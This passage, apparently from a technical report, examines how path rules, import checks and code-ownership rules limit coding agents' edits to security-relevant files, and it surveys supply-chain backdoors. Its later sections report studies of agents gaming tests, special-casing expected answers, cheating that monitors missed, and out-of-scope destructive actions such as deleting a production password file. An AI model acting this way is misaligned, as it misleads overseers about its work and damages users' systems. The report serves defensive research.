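Hossen's measurements give a rough check on the invented figure of 45 percent. If a standing approval covered each full set of files, someone would have to renew it after 542 of 5,251 commits, about one in ten. The rate varied widely with what the files did, from 2 percent for policy decisions to 47 percent for reusable steps in automated builds. The invented figure is near the top of that range, which seems plausible for a behaviour that runs through the page the agent works on. Hossen's sets also exclude external packages, and changes to those account for four of the 18 tasks.

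Someone also has to list the closure correctly, which is hard. Hossen audited 30 candidate sets by hand, checking every reference from one file to another. Only eight needed no correction, and seven couldn't be completed at all. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, then tried to name the sets for four of the tasks. They covered all the audited files in 59 of 62 runs. Claude Code produced all three misses, and two of them, for a Terraform deployment, included none of its 42 Terraform files. Those answers had the same form as the complete ones, so a reader couldn't tell from the form that files were missing. Hossen recommends treating the agent's list as a proposal and checking it against a better source, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs.

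Skill authors rarely list every file a skill depends on. In an audit of 549 public skills, Zhu and Wang found 526 that came with extra files, and only 21 of those named every file in full. The proofs of several of their system's guarantees assume that the closure, the set of files a skill depends on, is complete, but the system can't establish completeness for arbitrary code.

Even a correct list goes out of date. After the colleague's four refactorings, a deny list of the original 12 files would miss `shared/ownership.py` and `access/permissions.py`, so it would cover 11 of the 13 files.

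### Biba's rule

The other repair leaves the deny list short and restricts what the protected code may depend on. Protected code must not import anything the agent can write. The idea comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), in which Kenneth Biba looked for ways to protect military computers against sabotage. Biba's best-known policy gives every program s and every file o an integrity level, il, and sets two limits on access to files:

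- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

So a program can't change anything more trusted than itself, and it can't take input from anything less trusted. Now suppose that a program s₁ reads file o₁ and changes file o₂, then another program reads o₂ and changes o₃, and so on. At every step

il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ)

The trust level can stay the same or fall along a chain of programs and files, but it can never rise. So nothing from a less trusted file can reach a more trusted one, however long the chain is.

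A path rule against editing is only the second of these limits. MITRE calls this arrangement a "ring policy" and concedes that it gives weaker assurance. It stops direct sabotage, but each program has to make sure for itself that whatever it reads is sound. One of the report's examples is a library routine that finds the best route for a logistics program. All users may run the routine, but it needs at least as much protection against changes as the most important program that calls it. The same is true of `shared/roles.py` in the invoice application. Biba also counts running a file as reading it, because the program gets its instructions from the file, so an import falls under the first limit.

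If the team adopts the import rule, it will immediately find violations, because `auth/permissions.py` imports both `shared/roles.py` and `shared/database.py`. Once the team moves those two files into the protected folder, protected code imports only other protected code, and P grows to five files. In the invented workload, the agent would then be unable to do the two database tasks as well as the two login tasks.

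The import check would also have stopped the first refactoring. It would have failed as soon as the colleague moved the ownership comparison into `shared`, while they still remembered the reason for the change. A path rule gives no such signal, which is the best argument for adding an import check to it.

Biba's full policy would be too strict for a web application, because the permission function has to read invoice numbers sent by untrusted customers. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A trusted model that never sees untrusted content can't do any task that depends on that content, so the design needs an endorsement channel, which lets some information across in a controlled way. The import rule is a looser version of Biba's policy that bars untrusted code but leaves the program to validate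 untrusted data. For code, review can serve as the endorsement. Someone reads a helper that the agent wrote and moves it into the protected folder.

Biba also considered letting a program read anything but lowering its level to that of the least trusted thing it has read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies this idea to agents, so that a model that reads untrusted data keeps only the privileges of the data's source. This may well suit an agent that reads a web page during one task, but it suits login code badly, because a single import from `shared` would take away the code's authority to decide anything. MITRE similarly complained that a program could lock itself out of files it needed to change and could regain access only by being restarted.

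### Where import checks stop

Import Linter, a tool for Python, can enforce the rule automatically. A team writes a contract that names the modules it wants to protect and the modules they must not import:

```toml
[[tool.importlinter.contracts]]
name = "Login code imports nothing the agent can write"
type = "forbidden"
source_modules = ["auth"]
forbidden_modules = ["pages", "shared"]
```

According to Import Linter's *Forbidden*, the check covers everything inside the named modules and follows indirect imports by default, so the contract fails if `auth` imports a module that imports `shared`. A check on direct imports alone would miss most of the closure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports that its own dependency tool, which returned only direct imports, was inadequate for tasks that involved several layers of a program. A team can list exceptions in the contract, so the contract belongs in P, as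 does the script that runs the check.

The contract names modules by location, so it is a kind of path rule. It doesn't protect `access`, so it misses the colleague's second refactoring if nothing left in `auth` imports the renamed module. Files can also enter the closure in ways other than imports.

Settings can decide which code runs. In Django, a common framework for Python web applications, the `AUTHENTICATION_BACKENDS` setting lists the classes that check a login, and Django tries each in turn if the one before it fails. According to the Django documentation, these classes can be anywhere on Python's search path. No import statement connects the login code to them, so an import check can pass even when the login depends on a file in a folder the agent can write to. The team has to guard the setting and every class it names. The check also misses settings that hold plain values, such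 as the list of staff roles.

Programs can also load a module whose name they work out while running. A tool that only reads the source cannot always determine which module that will be, but it can often detect the dynamic loading. tryke, a test runner that uses imports to decide which tests a change affects, looks for the two usual commands for dynamic loading and always reruns any file that contains one. The invoice team could similarly make the check fail whenever protected code loads a module dynamically, until a person has reviewed it.

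Import Linter can forbid `auth` from importing a named outside package if the team turns that option on. But Grimp, the library that maps the imports for it, doesn't include the imports that outside packages make. So the lock file has to be in P, and someone other than the agent has to approve package upgrades.

`build.sh` could also replace a module or generate a new one after the import check has run. MITRE describes an older version of this problem, in which a check confirms that a program uses only certain named files and then somebody renames them. It recommends enforcing the rule every time the system connects names to files. Python makes that connection each time the application starts, so the team should at least run the import check on the finished release as well as on the source. For builds that copy whole folders, Hossen concludes that the approval has to cover the folder or the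 entire commit.

### Forbidden paths and writable folders

So far the team has listed what the agent may not change. It could instead list the folders where the agent may write and block writes everywhere else. If W is the set of writable files, the condition is the same as before, because D(b) ⊆ P means that D(b) and W have no file in common. But the agent can no longer write to a file that nobody thought about, as it could under a deny list.

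Suppose the team lets the agent write only in `pages`, `tests` and `docs`. With the same invented numbers, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Closure protected at the start | After the four refactorings | Tasks affected, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny `auth` | 3 of 12 | 2 of 13 | 2 |
| Deny all 12 files | 12 of 12 | 11 of 13 | 18 |
| Write only in `pages`, `tests` and `docs` | 11 of 12 | 12 of 13 | 10 |

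The writable-folder rule works much better when the code moves. The new helper and the renamed module both end up outside the three writable folders, so the rule protects them without needing an update. It also affects fewer tasks than denying the whole closure, because the agent can still work on the invoice page. But that access also means the rule never fully meets the condition. The rule would also let the agent edit the tests, which the running application doesn't use but the team relies on to catch mistakes.

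Current products usually limit writes to the project as a whole, not to particular folders within it. OpenAI's standard workspace profile for Codex lets commands write throughout the project, apart from some protected folders. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write anywhere in the folder where the session started. Inside the project, both therefore work more like deny lists. A Codex user can make the project read-only and `pages` writable, because a more specific entry overrides a broader one. In Claude Code's permission rules, a deny entry always overrides an allow entry, so a team can't deny writes to the whole project and then allow them in one folder.

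The list of writable folders still needs Biba's other limit, which keeps trusted code from relying on less trusted code. If a colleague extracts a helper into `pages` instead of `shared`, the agent can rewrite it, and the permission code will use the rewritten version. The same risk applies to any trusted program that runs or reads files in a writable folder. Anthropic warns users who exempt a command from the sandbox that it may act on files the agent can write. An import check suits the list of writable folders well because one contract can forbid code outside those folders from importing from them. The contract would need an exception for `app.py`, which has to import the pages to show them.

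The invoice page would then be the only file in the closure that the agent can write. The import rule can't protect it, because the page imports the permission code and not the other way round. The team could move the decision into protected code that fetches the invoice, checks its owner and passes on only what the customer may see. A careless edit to the page then couldn't remove the check. But the page's code could still open the database itself unless something limits what that code can do, and neither a path rule nor an import rule on `auth` does that.

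## Where do security-relevant changes land in real software?

The invoice application is an invented example, so it can't show whether real programs keep their security-relevant code in one place. Past vulnerability fixes give some evidence, because version control records which files developers changed. Of the thousands of fixes researchers have collected, most are small and many touch a single file. This helps path rules less than it might seem to, because a team has to write the rules before it knows which files future fixes will touch.

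### Cross-cutting concerns

Permission checks, like logging and error handling, are a cross-cutting concern, meaning logic that many modules need and no single module can contain. In the invoice application, one function decides who may open an invoice, but every page that shows an invoice has to call it. If the application grows to 30 such pages, the function is still in one file, but the calls to it are spread across 30, mixed in with code that fetches data and lays out tables.

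Developers often get a cross-cutting concern wrong by leaving something out. Suppose the agent adds a page that exports invoices as a spreadsheet without calling the permission function. One customer can now download another's invoices. The vulnerability is in a new file in `pages`, where the team asked the agent to work, and `auth` is unchanged.

Teams can reduce the scatter by running a shared check before every page, which many web frameworks support. The invoice team could put one in `app.py`, and new pages would get it automatically. This works well for checking that someone has logged in, but less well for checking who owns an invoice, because the check runs before the page looks up the invoice. A few pages, such as the login page, have to be exempt, so the team also has to protect the list of exemptions.

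### Fixes are narrower than the changes that cause them

Przymus, Weiner and colleagues studied 6,464 Linux kernel vulnerabilities in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026). They identified the commits that fixed the vulnerabilities and, where they could, the commits that introduced them. At least three quarters of the fixes changed a single file, and most added fewer than ten lines. The commits that introduced the vulnerabilities tended to change more files. At least half changed two or more, at least a quarter changed four or more, and the largest changed 920.

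Przymus and colleagues also read 23 of the large commits by hand. Nearly all were either complete new features or refactorings, and most were competent work that other developers had reviewed. One refactoring of the display code introduced a vulnerability by renaming a variable, which is also the type of refactoring that coding agents do most often.

A path rule has to be in place before someone introduces a vulnerability, so the broader commits are the better guide to what it must cover. But they are the less certain half of the data. Kernel maintainers often combine several patches into one before merging, which makes the original changes look larger than they were. The kernel project also assigns vulnerability numbers to almost any fix for a weakness or unexpected result, so the sample includes many ordinary bugs.

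*Investigating Vulnerability-Fixing Commits* (Almeida and Andrade, 2025) likewise found that fixes in other projects typically touch few files. The average is higher in *A ground-truth dataset of real security patches* (2021), where 8,057 security commits from 1,339 projects changed 33,866 files, or about four per commit. A fifth of those files were tests, and a few very large commits probably pull the average up. Even a small fix can involve several places in the code. In *Fixseeker* (2025), which draws on about 11,900 fixes from 2,832 projects, fixes with several separate edits outnumber those with only one.

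### Could anyone have predicted the file?

If vulnerabilities kept turning up in the same files, a team could list those files and protect them. Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues tested something close to this in *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007), using Mozilla, the code base behind the Firefox browser. They grouped its 13,111 C and C++ files into 10,452 components, mostly by pairing each source file with the header file that declares its contents. They used Mozilla's security advisories to identify the components in which developers had fixed vulnerabilities.

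By January 2007, developers had fixed vulnerabilities in 424 components, about 4 percent of the total. The ten components with the most advisories were in six different top-level folders. The top four all handled scripting, the part of a browser that runs programs from web pages, yet they were in three folders.

Over roughly the next six months, 149 components needed security fixes, and 68 of them had never had one before. A rule that protected every component with a known vulnerability would have missed almost half of these components. Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that past vulnerabilities don't predict future ones well.

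That seems too harsh, given their numbers. The 424 components on the list made up 4 percent of the code base but 54 percent of the components that needed fixing later. A component with a past vulnerability was about 28 times as likely to need another fix as one without. The list is therefore very useful for deciding what to review first, but it missed 46 percent of the components that later needed fixing, which is far too many for a rule that is supposed to guarantee something.

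Imports also helped to identify vulnerable components. Of the 14 components that imported a file called `nsNodeUtils.h`, 13 had needed a security fix. Neuhaus and colleagues trained a statistical model on two thirds of the components and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 40 random splits. When the model used function calls, about 70 percent of the components it flagged were vulnerable, compared with 4 percent of components picked at random. When it used imports, it found 45 percent of the vulnerable components. The researchers' explanation is that imports show what kind of work a component does, and some kinds are riskier; they don't claim that an import causes a vulnerability.

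The study didn't test folders as a predictor, so it can't show that imports are a better predictor than location. It also covers only one C++ project, as it stood almost twenty years ago. But imports have an advantage for code that moves. Renaming `auth/permissions.py` to `shared/access.py` changes the file's path but leaves most of its imports the same.

### CODEOWNERS

Human developers have had path rules of their own for years. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, a project can include a file called `CODEOWNERS` that assigns people or teams to paths. When someone opens a pull request, a proposed change for others to review, GitHub asks the owners of the affected files to review it. For the invoice application, the file might contain:

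```
*            @firm/web
/auth/       @firm/security
/.github/    @firm/security
```

According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the last pattern that matches a file determines who owns it. A change to `auth/permissions.py` therefore goes to the security team, and a change to `pages/invoices.py` goes to the web team. By default GitHub only requests a review from the owners, but an administrator can require an owner's approval before merging. GitHub reads the `CODEOWNERS` file from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. The third line gives the `CODEOWNERS` file itself an owner, as GitHub recommends.

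If a colleague moves the permission function to `shared/access.py`, the first pattern, a catch-all, matches the new path. Later changes then go to the web team, who may know much less about permissions. Without the catch-all, the file would have no owner, and anyone with write access could approve changes to it. The same is true of any new file that no pattern matches.

The move should still go to the security team for review, because it removes a file from `auth`. Someone who knows the code then has one chance to notice the move and ask for a new pattern, a chance that an agent's deny list doesn't provide.

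### Push rules

GitHub can also reject a change earlier, when someone uploads commits to a repository. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a push rule called "Restrict file paths", which takes up to 200 file path patterns. If a commit changes a matching file, GitHub refuses the push unless the person has permission to bypass the rule. Push rules work only in private and internal repositories (and their forks), and only on certain paid plans.

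A GitHub push rule checks the commits, regardless of which program changed the files. If a formatter rewrites `auth/login.py`, the agent's harness may miss the edit, but GitHub will still refuse the push. The rule matches files by path, however, so it allows a push that rewrites the permission function in `shared/access.py`.

Since August 2026, teams have been able to add exceptions to these rules, according to GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026). The feature is in public preview. GitHub's example blocks JAR files, which contain compiled Java programs, everywhere except in the folder where a common build tool keeps its own. The invoice team could presumably block every path except `pages`, `tests` and `docs`, which would turn the push rule into a list of writable folders, but the team's own developers would then need permission to bypass it.

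### Do owners review what they own?

Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found a `CODEOWNERS` file in 675 of the 10,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and 645 of those files were valid. Few projects distinguished finely between paths. In 430 projects, the rules covered at least 90 percent of the files, often through a single catch-all pattern, and in 127 they covered at most 10 percent.

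Lulla and colleagues see a tendency to protect files such as build steps and dependency lists, but the counts make it look weak. Only ten of the 645 projects had a pattern specifically for the top-level `package.json`, which lists a JavaScript project's dependencies, and 14 had one for the folder that holds GitHub's automated build steps. In many other projects, broader patterns cover these files but don't single them out for a specialist's attention.

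Lulla and colleagues checked whether owners took part in reviews in 81 projects with high coverage and 81 with low coverage. For each project, they looked at the most recent merged pull request that changed an owned file. An owner had reviewed, approved or merged it in 42 percent of the high-coverage projects and 38 percent of the low-coverage ones. These figures mix projects that require an owner's approval with projects that only request a review, so they don't measure how well required approval works.

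After projects adopted `CODEOWNERS`, their code owners did more reviewing, and their reviewing per pull request stayed above its earlier level for the rest of the first year. The study didn't measure whether this led to fewer vulnerabilities.

### event-stream and XZ Utils

Two well-known attacks took effect through files that a reviewer of the main source code would have had little reason to open.

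event-stream was a JavaScript library with roughly two million downloads a week. In September 2018, its new maintainer added a small package called flatmap-stream to its dependencies. At that point the package was harmless. In October, a new version of it appeared with code for stealing from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The affected release of event-stream accepted small updates to its dependencies automatically, so people who installed that release now received the harmful code, although nobody had edited the release since September.

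A reviewer of event-stream would have seen one new line in `package.json`, adding a package that was then harmless. Reading flatmap-stream's public source wouldn't have helped, because the harmful code was only in the copy distributed by npm, the JavaScript package registry. Copay's developers would have seen even less, because event-stream was an indirect dependency. A lock file would have kept out the October version of flatmap-stream until someone updated the file, which is a good reason to count it as part of the dependency closure.

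XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In February and March 2024, one of its maintainers released two versions with a backdoor, hidden code that would have given its author access to other people's machines. The code was in the project's test folder, inside two binary files that looked like samples of compressed data. A build script extracted it and added it to the finished library. The crucial part of that script was only in the archives that the maintainer released for download, not in the Git repository, where other developers would have looked for changes.

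The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers. On some Linux distributions, OpenSSH loads the XZ library indirectly, through another library. The attacker could therefore change how logins worked without touching OpenSSH's own code. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins were using too much processor time.

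The XZ case also shows a weakness in the invoice team's list of writable folders. The team lets the agent write in `tests` because the running application doesn't use those files. But in XZ, the build used the test files, so they belonged to the closure. If `build.sh` ever copies or reads anything from `tests`, the agent can affect the release by writing there.

These cases are good evidence that a file's location is a poor guide to whether changing it affects security. A team could have protected every source file of event-stream or OpenSSH and still have shipped the harmful code. The cases became famous partly for being unusual, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. They also aren't evidence of how often coding agents would do the same, because in both attacks a person first gained a project's trust and then abused it. Ownership rules offer little protection against someone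 who is already an owner. An agent working on the invoice page is much more likely to cause trouble by accidentally picking a bad package.

### How often agents change dependencies

Agents already do a fair amount of security work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) covers more than a thousand security-related pull requests by agents. Some refactored security-sensitive code, strengthened login or input checks, or changed dependencies.

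Two studies of the same collection of agents' pull requests report very different counts of dependency changes. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests. About 24,000 of these changes (about 45 percent) added a package. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found 2,128 added packages, in 345 (1.3 percent) of 26,760 pull requests.

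Part of the gap comes from scope. Twist and Zhang covered four languages, while Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems. Twist and Zhang also ignored lock files, which list packages that other packages bring in. A single pull request that sets up a new project can add dozens of packages, so counting changes gives a higher figure than counting pull requests. But Twist and Zhang found additions in only nine of 7,480 pull requests for TypeScript and JavaScript, which is hard to believe for languages whose programmers add packages constantly. The true rate is probably above 1.3 percent, but neither study establishes what it is.

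Singla and colleagues also checked the versions that agents and people chose against the vulnerabilities that were public at the time:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen version had a known vulnerability | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| A safe version already existed, among those | 87% | 83% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus vulnerabilities introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

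The agents' worse result in the last row may reflect a difference in the jobs people and agents were doing. Developers often upgrade a package because they have heard about a vulnerability in it, which would raise the human score whatever the agents did. The third row is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing agents with people. It shows that when an agent chose a vulnerable version, it could nearly always have chosen a safe one.

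Models seem to do worse when they write down versions without looking them up. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), models from ten families named at least one version with a known vulnerability in 37 to 56 percent of tasks when they gave the versions alongside the code. All ten families favoured the same small set of vulnerable versions, which suggests that they had picked them up from similar training data. (These percentages count tasks, each of which may involve several packages, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2.5 percent above.)

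Newer models still choose out-of-date package versions in some ecosystems. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 programming tasks to two agents. One was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and the other was OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent did every task three times, and no task mentioned a dependency. When the agents added the expected package, Claude chose an out-of-date version in 42 of 146 runs (29 percent) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39 percent).

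Most of Claude's failures came from runs that involved GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automated builds. Both agents chose an out-of-date version in all 30 of those runs. Without them, the rates fall to 10 percent for Claude and 22 percent for DeepSeek. In Python and JavaScript, neither agent chose an out-of-date version, mainly because they used package tools that look up the latest release. So the tool an agent uses to add a package may matter as much as the model.

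YUL, a tool built by Sharma and colleagues, looks up each package an agent tries to add and blocks old versions. With YUL, Claude ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 runs where it had first chosen an old one. But not every old version is vulnerable, and for about a month in 2024 the latest release of XZ Utils contained a backdoor. Some teams wait several days before accepting any new release, which gives others time to find such problems but leaves known vulnerabilities in place for longer.

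If the invoice team made the harness ask before the agent edits `requirements.txt`, it would still miss some added packages, because many package managers can install a package and record it in the project's list with one command, without the agent editing the file. YUL therefore checks package commands as well as file edits. In GitHub Actions, both agents referred to build steps by tags such as `v4`, which stand for the current release in that series, so the code that runs in the build can change without any change to the file that names it.

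## What do agents do when some files are off limits?

After a path rule blocks an edit, an agent might stop and report the problem, do the job in an acceptable way, or get the same unwanted result by changing a file the rule doesn't cover. Only experiments can show how often each happens, and most controlled experiments protect test files and count how often agents cheat to pass the tests. This section therefore uses cheating on tests as a stand-in for security-relevant changes, which are those that alter who can do what, what data can leave, or which checks run.

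Cheating on a test and weakening a permission check can achieve the same result. The invoice team's failing page test would pass if the agent edited the test, loosened the permission function or added an exception to the page, and a rule protecting one of these files leaves the agent free to change the other two. But agents have an unusually good reason to cheat on tests, because passing them often finishes the task, whereas few tasks give an agent any reason to weaken a permission check. So these experiments are better evidence of where agents turn when a file is protected than of how often they would damage login code.

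### Removed or shifted?

Suppose that, with no rule in place, a share p of runs end with an unwanted change in the files a team plans to protect, and a further share q end with one only in other files. The team then enforces the rule, and the share with an unwanted change in other files becomes q′. The fraction of the blocked changes that moved elsewhere is

d = (q′ − q) / p

A d of 0 means the rule removed the behaviour it blocked, and a d of 1 means all of it moved to other files and the rule achieved nothing. For example, without a rule, 20 percent of runs might make unwanted changes to `auth` and another 5 percent might make them only in other files. If a rule on `auth` raises the second figure to 12.5 percent, d is 0.375. More than a third of the blocked changes moved, but the rule still halved the share of runs with unwanted changes, from 25 percent to 12.5.

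### Impossible tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, so any pass counted as cheating. They took tasks from two established benchmarks and used a model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the task description. In some tasks, one test expected a wrong value, such as 3 where the correct answer was 2, and in others, two tests contradicted each other. They told agents in the prompt not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

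The models, which date from 2025, cheated far more in large projects than on small problems. On 349 tasks from real projects with many files, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the versions with one wrong value and 54 percent of the contradictory ones. It passed 2.9 percent of the 103 single-function problems with one wrong value.

Models also differed in how they cheated. On the contradictory project tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each making up more than 14 percent of their cheats. One was editing the tests, and the other three change the program but not the tests, for instance by returning the expected answer only for the input that a test uses.

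Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests. Agents cheated most when they could read and edit the tests. When the tests were hidden, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only tests came in between. Agents did about as well on honest work as with full access, and edits to the tests no longer helped them, but they could still cheat by changing the program.

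Making the tests read-only reduced cheating particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing them. If the model had replaced every blocked edit with another cheat, the limit would have made no difference, so d, the share of blocked edits replaced this way, was clearly below 1. For GPT-5 and o3, there was less test editing to prevent.

The researchers enforced read-only access by restoring the original tests before scoring, which isn't quite a path rule. An agent could presumably edit a test, see it pass, and find out only after submitting that the edit hadn't counted. If the harness refuses the edit instead, the agent finds out immediately and has more time to try something else or to stop.

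When agents could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory project tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. For some models, then, including a way to hand the problem back in a refusal message might do as much good as the refusal itself.

Cheats that leave the tests alone can be hard to spot. Two Claude models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on the single-function problems but only 42 to 65 percent in the larger projects. Some of the missed cheats came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions. If limiting access to the tests does move some cheating into the program, that cheating may be the kind that reviewers miss.

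### When an honest solution exists

Most tasks that a path rule interferes with are not impossible. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on solvable, multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs, with shortcuts left within reach. In the ordinary environment, 6.5 percent of runs took a shortcut. Thaman then tried four protective measures, separately and together:

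| Measure | Runs that took a shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Unpredictable file names or codes | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict parsing | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Of the four measures, reduced file access is the closest to a path rule. The agent could see only a read-only folder of inputs, a folder for results and some scratch space, and this restriction alone cut shortcuts by more than a third. With all four measures, agents completed 82.8 percent of their tasks, almost the same as the 83.2 percent without them.

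The table also contains some indirect evidence against shifting, in which agents blocked from one shortcut take another. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, while the combination achieved 5.7. If agents had simply shifted, the combination would have achieved more than the sum, because each measure would have done little alone. So a single measure was often enough to stop a shortcut, and several measures stopped some of the same ones. This doesn't rule out some shifting, and Thaman gives no breakdown of the shortcuts that survived.

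In one run, o3 was supposed to search a large log, but it found an index that contained the answers and copied them. When the index was absent, the same agent searched the log and solved the task honestly. The limit worked here by removing the shortcut while still letting the agent search the log.

Shortcuts became more common for all 13 models when the honest work was harder. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, took them in 1.8 percent of runs on the harder ones. A rule on `auth` that forces the invoice team's agent into a long and awkward fix could have the same effect, because it also makes honest work harder.

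### Cheating in the file the agent has to write

Newer models may not touch the tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude 5.5 models on the single-function problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. Further runs, in which the prompt announced a review, brought the total number of cheats to 55.

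The agents in the study were free to edit the tests, so it didn't measure the effect of a path limit. Yet none of the 55 cheats left an edited test behind. Each time, the agent wrote a special case into its own solution to fit the faulty test. A path rule blocking edits to the tests would not have prevented any of these cheats, because the agent has to edit the solution file to do the task.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) also let agents edit everything. Their 154 programming-contest problems were mostly solvable, but nine had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI cheated on 22 to 44 percent of those nine and on at most about 2 percent of the rest, not counting partial solutions that happened to pass some tests. In nearly all cases of cheating, the agent put expected answers into the solution. Gemini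 changed the testing script once, although its solution was correct anyway. In a few other runs it deleted the script after passing, apparently to tidy up.

| Agents | Tasks | Cheats that changed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models and Qwen3-Coder in *ImpossibleBench* | large projects, contradictory tests | over 79% |
| GPT-5 and o3 in *ImpossibleBench* | large projects, contradictory tests | 14 to 58% |
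| Three coding agents in *EvilGenie* | contest problems | about 1 in 14 |
| Claude 5.5 models in *Truthgate* | contest problems | 0 of 55 |

(The 58 percent is a ceiling, since each of the other three methods accounts for at least 14 percent.)

A path rule on the tests therefore ranges from very useful to useless, depending on the agent and the task. One likely reason is project size. In a contest problem, the agent is already writing the relevant function, and adding a special case takes a line or two. In a large project, editing the test may be easier than finding the right place for a special case. Gabor and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that it makes more sense to correct a wrong test than one that is merely too strict. The models also differ in age, and nobody has tested the latest ones in all these settings.

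A check on the final commit can miss edits that an agent made and then undid. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet edited a test, ran it, and restored the original in the next step. A rule that refuses the edit would have stopped this.

### Which rules caught the cheats

Ghosh also compared a set of fixed rules with a model that judged each run. The rules caught 27 of the 55 cheats and the judge caught all 55, and each flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Most of the 27 catches did not come from path rules.

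Four of the fixed rules concerned location or particular files, and checked for changes to test files, added test infrastructure, tampering with the program that runs the tests, and reads outside the agent's folder. Another checked for network access. The last, a content rule, checked whether the solution contained values copied from the tests. None of the cheats left a changed test or tampered with the test program, so the rules against those had almost nothing to catch. The content rule alone caught 20 of the 44 cheats held back for testing it, so it accounts for at least 20 of the 27.

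The fixed location rules caught all 60 scripted runs that interfered with the tests in various ways. The rules were written for this kind of cheating, but the models didn't choose it.

A written instruction changed Sonnet's choices more. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent not to write special cases for the tests, cut its cheats from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. A path rule can't prohibit that behaviour directly because it can only name files. An instruction doesn't guarantee compliance, and Ghosh tried this one on only one model. But the result suggests that teams should tell the agent why a folder is off limits as well as enforce the limit.

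### Changes nobody asked for

Agents also overstep when they have nothing to gain. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary requests and recorded anything the agents did beyond what was asked. In one scenario, the user asked for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files, two of which were rubbish. Claude Code deleted all five, including `.env.old`, the only copy of the production passwords.

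A widely repeated figure from this study comes from Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 on 76 scenarios. The agent never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs after the researchers removed that passage and changed nothing else. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, gives this figure as the upper end of the measured range and adds that none of the access-control papers in a survey of 39 works deals with the problem.

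Qu and colleagues found a higher rate than 17.1 percent on their main set of 500 scenarios, where Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs. The same model overstepped in only 1.1 percent under OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before it continues. So the harness made more difference than the model. The rates are probably a little high, because a person who checked a sample of the flagged runs found about a quarter of them acceptable.

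A path rule could have saved the password file, but only if somebody had thought to cover `.env.old`.

Many of these oversteps look like misunderstandings. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on 128 operations tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old build files. With the original requests, 13 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes under Claude Code, 54 under Codex and 24 under Qwen Code. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in these runs, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits to each request, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs.

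An agent can hardly respect a limit it hasn't been told about. A path rule states a limit and enforces it, so it should help with misunderstandings about files. But many of the targets in these tasks were services, Git branches and running jobs, and the limits depended on who owned them.

Much of the overstepping happens inside files the agent has to edit, where a path rule can't help. In the code-writing tasks of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, OpenHands with GPT-5 altered the description of the function it was completing in 59 percent of runs, though most of those edits were probably harmless. It changed unrelated files in only 0.5 percent. But in file-management tasks, which include moving functions between files, OpenHands with a smaller Qwen model changed unrelated files in 21.5 percent of runs, and GPT-5 in another harness, smolagents, deleted files without being asked in 24 percent. Path rules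 may therefore be most useful during restructuring, which is also when they go out of date.

### After a refusal

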